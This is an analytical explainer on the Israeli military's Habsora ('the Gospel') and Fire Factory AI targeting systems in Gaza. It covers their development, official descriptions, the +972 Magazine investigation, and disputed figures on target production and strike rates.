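# The Gospel (Habsora) and Fire Factory: Israeli military AI for targeting in Gaza

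## Why the Israeli military set out to produce targets faster, 2014 to 2021

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is software that the intelligence branch of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) uses to find buildings and other sites in Gaza that analysts might recommend bombing. Fire Factory is separate software that drafts air raid plans for approved targets. Both became widely known in 2023, when Israel began its heaviest bombing of Gaza and journalists started asking how much of the target selection humans still did.

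### What a target is, and what one costs to make

A target is a place, object or person that military intelligence staff have identified, documented and put forward for attack. The IDF (2024) allows its analysts to propose two kinds of target: objects that make a real contribution to the enemy's military effort through their nature, location, or current or intended use, and people who belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. Under its rules, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander separately decides whether to strike.

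Producing targets by hand was slow. For an investigation from late 2024, The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's intelligence systems. Several of them said that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep updating it, and that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target. The resulting entry gave exact coordinates, sometimes down to a particular floor of an apartment building.

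A target bank is the stock of such entries that a military holds ready. The Jerusalem Post (2023), which visited the headquarters that runs Israel's target bank, reported that in peacetime it consists mostly of Hamas and Hezbollah command centres, lookout posts and places where the groups make or store weapons. These tend not to move, but entries still go out of date, so staff check again close to the time of a strike that the target is still there and that civilians have not moved in.

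In *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, NPR, 2023), Tal Mimran, a lecturer at Hebrew University who worked for the Israeli government on targeting in earlier operations, estimated that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days. That is 60 to 120 working days of one officer's time per target.

### Running out

Targets collected at that rate can be used up quickly in a war. According to The National Interest's *Israel's Operation Protective Edge*, on the first night of the 2006 Lebanon war the air force carried out a plan that had taken six years of intelligence work, and by one disputed account destroyed half of Hezbollah's Iranian-supplied medium-range rockets. In *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, the analyst Noah Sylvia writes that in such wars the air force would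 run out of known targets after a few weeks. The 2014 Gaza war lasted 50 days, long enough for this to happen.

According to The Jerusalem Post, the shortage arose because the air force hit most of the high-quality targets in the opening days, and because Hamas and Islamic Jihad moved people and weapons out of the hiding places that Israeli intelligence had spent years finding. Rocket crews still revealed their positions when they fired. But finding a new command centre or a commander's new hiding place required fresh intelligence, which the old methods could not supply quickly.

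Meanwhile, the air force was planning a tenfold increase in the number of targets it could strike. Brigadier General Amikam Norkin, its chief of air operations, described the programme before the 2014 war. Levitt's *Israeli Air Force Re-Organization Aims for Expanded Capacity* gives Norkin's starting point as 1,500 targets in the eight days of the November 2012 Gaza operation, and the goal as 15,000. One team of 20 officers, working at the top of Mimran's range, would need about 120 years to find 15,000 targets, though the IDF had many such teams.

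It is harder to say how badly a shortage of targets affected the 2014 campaign. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), a US group that promotes military cooperation with Israel, sent retired American officers to study the next major round of fighting, an 11-day war in May 2021. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) put the total for that war at over 1,500 targets, at least as many as in all 50 days of the 2014 war. If so, the 2014 average was at most about 30 a day, compared with nearly 190 a day in 2012. The drop could reflect a shortage of targets or a difference in how two organisations counted them, and the sources do not show which.

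### A directorate for targets

Aviv Kochavi became chief of staff in 2019 and ordered the creation of the General Staff Targeting Directorate (also called the Targets Directorate) to bring together every unit that worked on finding targets. IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019) reported that the directorate's targeting centre opened that March at the Glilot base, near Tel Aviv. Major General Tamir Hayman, then head of the Military Intelligence Directorate, inaugurated the centre. The Targeting Directorate belongs to the Military Intelligence Directorate but serves the whole military. It was designed to use machine learning from the beginning, and it worked on Gaza first.

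In a later essay for an Israeli security institute, Hayman and Kaduri (2023) present "exposure" of the enemy as a core element of Kochavi's idea of victory, since an army cannot wipe out what it has not accurately located. Kochavi's multi-year plan, Tnufa ("Momentum"), therefore paired more bombs with more intelligence to aim them. Their essay is an insider's account, but it fits the sequence of events.

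Kochavi said the directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers. The Jerusalem Post reported 200 trained targeting soldiers at one site in 2023, who were 24 or 25 years old on average and had completed a three-month course. Before 2019, such staff worked in many different places. They phoned one another on a special internal line, and someone in the air force might write the details down by hand and then type them into another system. Some units did not want to share information at all. According to JINSA, military intelligence moved its data onto a single platform, loosened classification procedures and sometimes disbanded units that were ineffective or resisted the change. A good part of any gain in speed therefore came from bringing people and files together, rather than from algorithms.

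The algorithms came largely from Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence branch. Brumfiel, citing posts on the IDF's website, reports that the unit developed Habsora and that the system won a top innovation award in 2020. The Washington Post gives much of the credit to Yossi Sariel, who championed the system and wrote in a book that machines could break the "human bottleneck" in wartime targeting. Sariel did not take command of the unit until February 2021, after the award. By then the unit had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. A former military official told the newspaper that the ambition was to train AI to "imitate the work of the targeting officer".

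Kochavi recalled that one senior general was not persuaded and told him, around the time the directorate was founded, that "artificial intelligence doesn't win wars".

### The "first AI war"

In May 2021, Israel fought Hamas and Islamic Jihad for 11 days in an operation it named Guardian of the Walls. The IDF dates Habsora's first operational use to this war, and Sylvia (2025) dates Fire Factory's first combat use to it as well. A senior intelligence official, in Ynetnews' *How data and AI drove the IDF operation in Gaza*, called it an artificial intelligence war, the first in which the IDF had adopted something like machine learning. The label caught on, partly because officers liked it. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice-president for policy, whom Israeli intelligence briefed that year, told The Washington Post that "the world's first AI war" was all the senior commanders wanted to talk about.

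The target bank still ran down. Ynetnews' *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit*, published during the fighting, quotes an officer in military intelligence's research division: "We have carried out plans that we have been working on for years." Unlike in 2014, the IDF replenished the bank quickly. JINSA reports that after using up much of the pre-war set, the IDF generated several hundred new targets in a matter of days, work that could once have taken a year. Much of the data came from drones, F-35 aircraft and tanks, which recorded where Hamas units moved and fired from.

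### Fifty a year, a hundred a day

The best-known figures for the change come from Kochavi, who gave them to the Israeli news site Ynet in June 2023, about five months after leaving office. He said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war, "once this machine was activated", it generated 100 new ones every day (Ynetnews, *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*). The air force attacked half of them.

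Kochavi's "machine" was the Targeting Directorate, which he had described in the previous sentence as "a unit comprising hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities". He did not name Habsora in that passage, but people often read "the machine" as Habsora. The Washington Post does so when it introduces the quotation with the words "Before the Gospel".

Brumfiel gives a much lower figure, reporting that Israel struck 1,500 targets in 2021 and that approximately 200 of them came from the Gospel. Those 200 are 13 per cent of the targets struck, or about 18 a day over the 11-day war. If the directorate had kept up Kochavi's rate for the whole war, it would have produced 1,100 new targets, and Israel would have struck 550 of them, more than a third of the total.

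The two figures need not conflict. Kochavi counted the targets that a large staff produced with many tools, while Brumfiel's figure covers only one of those tools. Kochavi's 100 a day also includes targets that were never attacked. He did not say how many days the machine ran, and at 50 strikes a day, it would reach 200 in four days. JINSA's account is consistent with such a short run, since it places the burst of new targets mainly in the second half of the war.

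The figure of 200 is itself uncertain. It appears to come from a talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, whom the press named only as Colonel Yoav. According to IsraelDefense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, Yoav said that intelligence had used the unit's AI tools to create a bank of 200 new targets. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reports him saying that new digital methods "helped produce" them. Both articles describe targets produced, not struck, and Yoav doesn't credit Habsora in either. The tool he discussed most looks for people by starting from known militants and ranking others by their connections and other features. IsraelDefense lists the Gospel as an earlier system, which this tool joined. Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024)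 nonetheless cites the 200 in a passage about the Gospel, much as Brumfiel does. The Washington Post, citing a talk at the same university with the same examples of targets, gives a total of 450 targets hit with the help of data science. That would be about 41 a day, close to Kochavi's 50.

The public record does not show how many of the 2021 strikes began as a suggestion from Habsora. It is somewhat more informative about the directorate's overall pace, though the claims differ enormously. According to JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'*, Kochavi made a far more modest comparison at a conference in November 2022 than the one he gave Ynet seven months later.

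| Source of the claim | Earlier pace | Later pace | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022, in JNS | One year for a given number of targets | One or two months for the same number | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 10 targets in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
| Mimran, December 2023, in Brumfiel | 50 to 100 in 300 days | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
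| Kochavi, June 2023, in Ynetnews | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in wartime | 730 times |

The 730-fold increase is a poor guide to what the new methods added because it compares a quiet year with the busiest days of a war, when fighters show themselves and surveillance is focused on Gaza. The pace Mimran later gave looks very much like a repeat of the 2021 figure of 200 targets, so it probably should not count as independent support. For steady output, a roughly tenfold rise is the most believable figure, though it comes from the IDF's description of its own success.

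Even a tenfold rise changes what an intelligence service looks for. The Jerusalem Post gives the example of a vague report that places a low-ranking militant near a small, half-hidden "green and orange wall". Before 2019 nobody would have followed it up, because the unit had to spend its time on senior commanders, but now it had time to search. The newspaper wrote that this "could certainly lead to more errors or lower standards", and added that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

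### The rejected targets nobody kept

JINSA's officers approved of nearly everything the IDF did in 2021, which gives some weight to a flaw they mention only briefly. They found that the IDF lacked data to teach its algorithms "what is not a target", because it had not kept records of the intelligence that analysts had examined and decided did not amount to a target.

A classifier is a program that sorts things into groups, here "target" and "not a target", and it normally learns from labelled examples of both. Suppose that known rocket stores tend to have a covered yard and vans that visit at night. Those features help only if bakeries and car workshops mostly lack them, and the program can learn that only from examples of bakeries and car workshops. If it sees only rocket stores, little in its training data narrows its criteria, and it may flag many other buildings with covered yards. The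 cases that analysts rejected would have been the most useful examples, because each had looked military enough to examine but turned out not to be.

The lack of records of rejected targets also makes the error rate hard to measure. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 buildings, 100 have a military use and a program finds 90 of them. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,900, it raises 99 false alarms, and just under half of its suggestions are right. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent, it raises 495 false alarms, and only about 15 per cent are right. Developers cannot tell which error rate their program has without a set of buildings that somebody has checked and cleared.

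Engineers can train software on positive examples alone, or treat unlabelled buildings as probable non-targets. JINSA did not say which method the IDF used, or report that the software had flagged too much. Brumfiel applies JINSA's finding to the Gospel and writes that the system's training "had been biased" as a result. That is a reasonable inference, but JINSA reported only the gap in the data. It also described a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms learned from past targets and so found more that resembled them. A program that is not trained on its analysts' rejections could entrench a mistake in the same way.

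No public account reports that the IDF has closed the gap. Misztal told Brumfiel in December 2023 that "hopefully, they've been able to rectify" it. The closest evidence of a fix is Colonel Yoav's remark, in The Jerusalem Post's report of his talk, that his unit used intelligence officers' feedback to improve its algorithm. That feedback could include rejections, but Yoav did not say so and was describing the tool for finding people. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the military's models while they were in operational use. In its statement on Habsora, last revised in October 2026, the IDF says an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, but it does not mention training data.

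## What the military disclosed in 2023: how targets are recommended and raids planned

In July 2023, less than three months before the war in Gaza began, Israeli officials told Bloomberg that the IDF was using two AI systems to prepare air strikes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), the first searches huge amounts of data and recommends targets, a description that fits Habsora, and the second, Fire Factory, puts together the raids that follow. In The Japan Times' version of the same report, an IDF official said that people vet and approve individual targets and raid plans.

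The officials would not comment on specific operations. Ynetnews' summary of the report, *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report*, notes that the Defense Ministry had earlier refused to disclose its role in developing AI tools, and that the IDF does not comment on private defence contracts. The military had previously acknowledged that it was hard to see how algorithms reach their conclusions. It said that soldiers scrutinise the systems closely and can review how they reach a decision.

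### What Fire Factory does

Fire Factory starts from data about targets the military has already approved. It can calculate munition loads for thousands of targets, rank them, assign them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. Human operators then vet and approve the plan.

The claim about Fire Factory's speed comes from Colonel Uri, head of the IDF's digital transformation unit. "What used to take hours now takes minutes," Uri said, with a few more minutes for human review. Inquirer Technology's *Israel AI facilitates military operations*, which relays the remark from the Hindustan Times, presents it as a comment on the benefits of AI in general, so it may not refer to Fire Factory alone. The remark is also hard to test because it doesn't include the size of a raid or the number of planners.

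Planning of this kind suits a computer, as a simple example shows, though the example does not describe how Fire Factory works. Suppose ten aircraft must each attack a different one of ten targets. The first aircraft can take any of the ten, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives 10 × 9 × ... × 1 = 3,628,800 possible plans. A planner who checked one plan every second without stopping would need 42 days to check them all. For 20 aircraft and 20 targets, a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 77 years.

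Sending each aircraft in turn to its nearest target can waste a lot of flying time. Say aircraft A is 10 minutes from a tunnel and 12 from a rocket store, while aircraft B is 15 minutes from the tunnel and 40 from the store. If A takes the tunnel and B the store, their flights total 50 minutes. If they swap, the total is 27. Mathematicians worked out in the 1950s how to find the best pairing without listing every plan, and a laptop can now do it for 20 aircraft in a fraction of a second. Limits on fuel, weapons and timing can make the problem much harder, and software then often produces a good plan instead of the best one. None of this requires machine learning, and the IDF has not said which method Fire Factory uses.

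If a family home is on the target list by mistake, a planning program will assign it a bomb and a time, just as it would for a rocket store. Nobody has publicly described Fire Factory as rechecking whether targets are valid, so people have to catch such mistakes.

Accounts differ on what data the system uses. Ynetnews wrote that it examines data from previous attacks, while the Lieber Institute commentary mentions historical data about targets the military had previously authorised. A program that learned from past raids could repeat past practices, such as using a heavy bomb where a smaller one would do.

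Accounts differ more on where Fire Factory belongs in the process. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, Tal Mimran places it before Habsora. In this version, a system called the Alchemist collects information, Fire Factory sorts it into categories that might point to threats or targets, and Habsora turns the results into possible targets.

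But Mimran also co-wrote the Lieber Institute commentary, which says that Fire Factory calculates ammunition and proposes timelines, much as the officials told Bloomberg. The commentary compares it to a blend of two algorithms, Prometheus and FIRESTORM, that the US military used in a 2021 exercise. It also places Fire Factory in two phases of targeting, developing targets and analyzing which weapons could hit them, so the system may do some sorting as well. The officials' version is probably more reliable, since it comes from the military that uses the system and Mimran's written account largely agrees with it.

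Early in the war, technologists in the IDF's target production unit built an app called Benji that immediately assigns bombs, missiles or shells to targets, according to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*. It is unclear how Benji relates to Fire Factory. Ynetnews also describes a strike that was too urgent for a large raid plan. After a sensor detected a Hamas squad preparing to fire an anti-tank missile, intelligence staff located the squad and the military sent a nearby jet to attack it, all within six minutes.

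### The post of 2 November 2023

On 2 November 2023, nearly four weeks into the war, the IDF published a short web post about its Targets Directorate's use of Habsora. Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) translates the main passage. The IDF wrote that the system uses automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". It said the system rapidly extracts updated intelligence and gives a recommendation to a "researcher", meaning an intelligence analyst. The goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification.

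Brumfiel reports from the same post that the directorate could then send targets to the air force and navy, and directly to ground forces through Pillar of Fire, an app that commanders carry on military-issued smartphones and other devices. A senior intelligence officer quoted by The Times of Israel said that new tools were giving ground forces immediate updates on targets for the first time. During the 2006 Lebanon war, intelligence units typically did not share information with soldiers on the battlefield, according to The Washington Post.

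The post was also publicity, with dramatic music, a video of exploding buildings and a count of the targets struck. An unnamed spokesperson promised "minimal harm to those not involved".

"Complete match" could mean a rule for each strike, that no target goes forward unless a person has also identified it, or an engineering goal of making the software reach the answer an analyst would. RUSI reads it as a goal to meet before each strike, and points out that the IDF did not explain what happens when the software's recommendation differs from the analyst's. Either way, a match is strong evidence only if the analyst did not simply follow the software. Whether analysts did so later became a central point of dispute.

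In 2023, to promote its wartime intelligence work, the IDF advertised how quickly it was producing targets. Since 2024, in rebutting its critics, it has said more carefully that Habsora cannot select or generate targets on its own, and that the system suggests physical objects with "greater potential" of a link to an armed group. The two descriptions are compatible, since both leave it to an analyst to identify targets.

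### How Habsora finds a building

Most of what is known about how Habsora works internally comes from The Washington Post's sources, many of them anonymous. They said soldiers use it to query "the pool", a database that Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, built to hold all military intelligence. Hundreds of narrower algorithms make estimates from this data, and Habsora brings the estimates together.

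Developers trained one of these algorithms to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. Image recognition could also detect tiny changes in farmland over several years, which might indicate a tunnel. A former officer said that the tools reduced a week of work to 30 minutes. Mimran told AFCEA that the logic can, at certain points, be a simple "if/then" rule.

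A made-up case shows why combining estimates helps. One program detects disturbed soil in a field, another finds that a known militant's phone is there every week, and a third finds a text message about a delivery. Each finding has many innocent explanations, but together they give an analyst a good reason to look at that field. If one program is wrong, its mistake makes the combined result less reliable.

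Hamas operatives often used "batikh", the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell when people meant actual watermelons. An internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools failed to understand key slang, and two people told the newspaper that one tool's predictions were less accurate than a human officer's would have been. An analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources.

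### From data to strike

The IDF's statement on Habsora does not mention Fire Factory, so the full sequence has to be pieced together from separate accounts.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The military gathers intercepted communications, images, sensor readings, enemy documents and reports from human sources | Officially stated (IDF) |
| Other software | Separate programs sort the data and make predictions from it | Reported by sources (The Washington Post); Mimran, an outside expert, gives the same order (Brumfiel) |
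| Habsora | It combines datasets and suggests objects to examine | Officially stated (IDF) |
| Analyst | The analyst checks the basis of the suggestion and decides whether the object is a military target | Officially stated (IDF) |
| Approval | An intelligence officer approves the target, and a military lawyer validates it | Officer: officially stated (IDF). Lawyer: reported by sources (The Washington Post) |
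| Fire Factory | It proposes munitions, priorities, aircraft and a schedule, and people approve the plan | Stated by officials (Bloomberg Law; The Japan Times). That Habsora's targets go into it is an inference |
| Strike | An operational commander decides whether to attack | Officially stated (IDF). Whether this decision comes before or after Fire Factory's plan is unclear |

The IDF has not published Habsora's algorithm, training data, error rate or the share of its suggestions that analysts reject. The rejection rate would be especially useful. If analysts rejected nine suggestions in ten, Habsora would be just a source of leads. A rejection rate of one in a hundred could mean that the system is very accurate or that the checking is poor.

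### Is Habsora as capable as reported?

Some media reports suggested that Habsora produced finished targets, with estimates of civilian casualties, and that analysts only had to confirm them. Noah Sylvia, writing for RUSI, argued that the IDF was unlikely to be using such a sophisticated and autonomous system. It would have to take in many kinds of data, judge how relevant and reliable each item was, combine them with existing records and write a usable target profile, while also estimating civilian harm. Sylvia said this might be technically feasible but would put Habsora "miles beyond" any comparable system militaries had deployed.

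Sylvia thought it even less likely that a military would give such a system so much freedom in combat. Militaries still do not trust AI much, and Habsora's choices reportedly came without explanations. Commanders would probably want several human sources to cross-check a target before a strike, which would keep many of the directorate's analysts busy and offset some of the time saved.

Sylvia thought it much more likely that software looked for patterns in the data and marked places that deserved attention, while people created the actual targets. Militaries have used computers in targeting for decades, and even this modest role would speed up the work. Because the IDF had precision weapons and dense surveillance of Gaza, Sylvia concluded that most civilian harm from air strikes was "intentional and accounted for", and that human operators had knowingly approved every target.

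Later evidence supports Sylvia's conclusion better than the reasons for it. Since 2024, the IDF has described Habsora in much the same modest role Sylvia proposed, although the IDF has an interest in making the system sound modest. If hundreds of narrow programs share the work, as The Washington Post's sources said, no single program needs all the abilities Sylvia listed. The same sources said analysts could see the information behind a prediction, so the system was not completely opaque to them.

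The argument from distrust now looks weak, because former commanders of Unit 8200 worried about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit, and officers with that attitude might well give software a large role. However, Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas* reported that it was too early for AI to advise commanders on strategies or priority targets. That is hard to reconcile with Fire Factory's ranking of targets, but not with Habsora, whose suggestions go to analysts first.

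In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) was more cautious about what the systems can do, writing that nobody can determine this precisely while the IDF refuses access to them. By then, Sylvia also gave more weight to reports that human checks were perfunctory.

### American cloud and AI services

The IDF developed Habsora itself, but its intelligence staff also rely on American commercial software. For *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press report, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) examined internal company data and interviewed Israeli officers. They found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The multiple could be so large because use started very low. The storage figures are easier to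 interpret. The data the military kept on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes, roughly 350 times what it would take to store every book in the Library of Congress.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military uses Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to compile, transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance. Analysts can then search the text, for example for people giving each other directions, and cross-check what they find with the military's own AI systems to work out a location. By this account, the military uses commercial tools alongside its targeting systems, but this does not show that OpenAI's models run inside Habsora.

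One intelligence officer told the AP about targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew, but did not say which company's software produced the translations. The military says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription and translation model, sometimes makes up text that nobody said, but the AP's data did not show which OpenAI models the military used.

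Israel's military buys access to OpenAI's models through Azure, but OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with the military. Google and Amazon also supply cloud and AI services under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. Common Dreams, citing the Washington Post, reported that in November 2024 a Google employee requested access to the company's Gemini AI for the IDF, which wanted to build an assistant to process documents and audio.

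In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from the unit the next month, but continued to work with the Israeli military in other areas.

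## The +972 investigation and the count of targets, November and December 2023

On 30 November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, produced with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Four weeks earlier, the IDF had advertised how quickly Habsora helped it to produce targets. The investigation argued that this speed was one reason so many people in Gaza were dying. The authorities in Gaza had by then reported around 15,000 deaths.

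Abraham interviewed seven people who worked, or had once worked, in Israeli intelligence. Some of them had taken part in operations in Gaza with military intelligence or the air force. He also used official Israeli statements, as well as testimony and records from Gaza. He argued that the army had wider permission to bomb sites that were not distinctly military, accepted more civilian deaths per strike, and had more potential targets than ever before because of Habsora. He wrote that these changes "appear to have contributed" to the destruction, but did not rank them.

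### Towers and family homes

The sources used the term "power targets" for high-rises and public buildings, such as universities, banks and government offices, that the military bombs largely for the effect on civilian society. Three sources who had previously planned or carried out such strikes said the idea was to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The target file usually contained some link to a militant group. One source recalled being asked to look for high-rises "with half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas".

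The IDF spokesperson said on 11 October that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days were power targets. In the whole 2021 war, the military had hit nine, all high-rises. Part of the increase must come from using the term more broadly, because the IDF counted 312 power targets in one Gaza City neighbourhood, and they can hardly all have been towers. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, told reporters that every attack had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". The scale of these strikes is therefore undisputed, but the claim about their purpose depends on the sources, whose direct experience of power targets came from earlier wars.

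The sources said that in those wars the military emptied a tower before bombing it. That took two to three hours of phone calls, warning missiles and drone checks, and planners assumed that nobody would die. +972 Magazine found at least two residential high-rises that Israel had bombed without warning since 7 October. Residents of one, the 12-storey Al-Taj building, said about 120 people were buried under it. Abraham assumed that buildings like this were power targets. The IDF did not answer questions about specific attacks.

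Private homes are a separate category. The military had bombed the homes of senior Hamas commanders since 2008, but a security official who had worked on earlier operations said that it did not regularly mark the homes of junior members. The official believed that any operative's home now qualified, whatever the person's rank, but this was an outsider's impression of the current war ("to my understanding, today they can"). Other sources also described attacks on junior operatives' homes. The sources said that most of these homes had no military activity inside them.

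Five sources confirmed that the target file for a home states how many civilians a strike would probably kill. One said that a general directive called "Collateral Damage 5" allowed the military to attack every target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. Another said that commanders had knowingly approved the deaths of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill one top Hamas commander. The IDF now says that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and forbid strikes "on a category basis". A general ceiling doesn't necessarily break that rule, because officers could still assess each strike below it. But if they treated the ceiling as permission, as the source's description suggests, they could accept as many civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking militant as to kill a commander.

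The Guardian published a report on 1 December that drew on both the +972 testimony and separate interviews, so it is only partly an independent check. Its sources said that the targeting division had helped build a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants, and that Habsora had played a critical part in compiling lists of people the military was authorised to kill. A former senior military source told the newspaper that an algorithm estimated how many civilians remained in a building and gave a green, yellow or red signal.

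A year later, a soldier told The Washington Post how a signal of this kind worked in a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts estimated how many people were in a district by counting the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, then divided that estimate by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the light turned green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method leaves out children without phones and anyone whose battery is dead. It also applies a district's average to a single building, so a block can be full while the light is green if three-quarters of the district's residents have left and some of the rest have crowded into that block.

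### Who called it a factory

The phrase in the headline came from a former intelligence officer, who said that Habsora enabled the army to run a "mass assassination factory". Describing attacks on the homes of suspected militants, the officer said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality", and that a person would look over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Another source, who had worked in the Targeting Directorate, also compared the work to a factory. This source said that staff worked through a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

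The second account is useful because it concerns the workplace more than the software. Staff with a quota and a checklist tend to hurry with or without an algorithm. The sources said less about Habsora itself. They said it processed more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could, and that its recommendations included private homes where suspected operatives lived.

In its reply to +972 and Local Call, the IDF said that it follows international law, attacks military targets and does not attack civilians. It accused Hamas of placing fighters and equipment among civilians and using them as human shields, and some of Abraham's sources agreed that Hamas deliberately endangered civilians. The IDF also pointed to its warnings, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations. None of this answered the claims about Habsora. The military did not respond directly when Brumfiel asked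 about the system two weeks later, and it did not give a detailed rebuttal until June 2024.

Abraham began his case for the software's importance with the target shortages of earlier wars. Former intelligence staff said that after three weeks of bombing in 2014 and ten days in 2021, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had run out of targets of military value. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months. Abraham suggested that the explanation "may lie" in Habsora. He quoted no source saying how many of the targets came from it.

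### How fast Israel struck

+972 collected the figures for the earlier wars and for the first 35 days of this one. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) gives the same total of over 15,000 targets for 10 November. The 22,000 figure comes from Brumfiel's report of 14 December, and the rate beside it excludes the seven-day truce at the end of November.

| Period | Targets struck in Gaza | Days of fighting | Targets per day |
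|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 war | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| November 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 war | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 to 11 October 2023 | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |
| 7 October to 14 December 2023 | 22,000 | 62 | 355 |

The range for 2014 is several times the total that JINSA's comparison with 2021 implied. Breaking Defense's *Israeli Air Force struck 31,000 targets in four months of war* (2024) supports the higher range. It gives an average of 228 targets a day on all fronts for the first four months of the new war, more than twice the 2014 rate. The 2014 campaign was still slower than the one in 2012, but by much less than JINSA's figures suggest.

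Israel struck fewer targets per day in the 2021 war, the "first AI war", than in the 2008 or 2012 wars, which predated Habsora. The rate also depends on a war's length, its aims and the number of aircraft available, so finding targets faster does not automatically raise it.

The pace in 2023 was also uneven. On 17 November the IDF (2023) reported that it had struck over 16,000 targets. By 14 December the total had risen by about 6,000 in 20 days of fighting, or 300 a day, well below the average for the first five weeks. Brumfiel reports that the air force alone hit more than 3,500 sites in the two weeks after the truce, about 250 a day.

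### What the 12,000 were

The figure people most often connect with Habsora is the 12,000 targets the IDF announced on 2 November. Accounts differ on whether the IDF had identified or struck that many. Ynetnews used "identified" in its headline but reported in the article that the military had struck them. The Times of Israel also used "struck", and the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center (2023), an Israeli research institute, reported that Israeli forces had "attacked" approximately 12,000.

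A total of 12,000 strikes by 2 November is consistent with the IDF's other announcements. The IDF (2023) reported over 11,000 targets struck by 1 November, and its *Daily Recap* (2023) reported over 14,000 by 8 November.

The 12,000 targets did not necessarily all come from Habsora. The Washington Post wrote that the IDF had announced that the Gospel "helped it bomb 12,000 targets", which could easily be read as saying that the software had found them all. But the air force's version of the announcement, as reported by Defense Mirror, credits cooperation between intelligence, the air force, the navy and the Southern Command. It adds that about 1,200 targets had been "criminalized during the fighting", apparently a literal translation of a Hebrew term for designating something as a target. If so, the number of newly designated targets was only about a tenth of the number struck. The Times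 of Israel connects the 1,200 with the ground offensive, which had begun the previous Friday. If all of them were designated that week, the target centre was adding about 170 a day, and the total since 7 October would be higher than 1,200.

The same day, a senior intelligence official said that 90 per cent of the targets hit through the joint efforts of AI and intelligence staff were now "generated and struck in real-time", according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023). As a share of all 12,000 strikes, that would be 10,800 new targets, nine times the number in the announcement. The official may have meant only the targets that supported the ground invasion, or may have counted anything that troops and sensors spotted during the fighting.

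### Mimran's estimate, per officer

Tal Mimran, the former government adviser on targeting, told Brumfiel that Habsora and its associated systems could suggest around 200 targets in 10 to 12 days. His estimate for a team of 20 officers working manually comes to 60 to 120 officer-days per target. At the software's rate, the same team would spend about one officer-day per target.

But Mimran did not say the staff would stay the same size. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory" early in the war. If all 300 were needed to produce 200 targets in 10 to 12 days, each target would have taken 15 to 18 officer-days, and the work per target would have fallen by a factor of three to eight. The rest of the 50-fold or greater increase in speed would have come from having more people.

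Mimran also said that the officers "produce" targets while the software can "suggest" them, and these are different because an analyst must still examine each suggestion. The estimate compares an ordinary working year with a short burst, and it counts a rocket launcher in a field as the same amount of work as a command post under a hospital. It is good evidence that someone who knew the old process thought the new one was far faster, but it is a weak measurement of how much faster.

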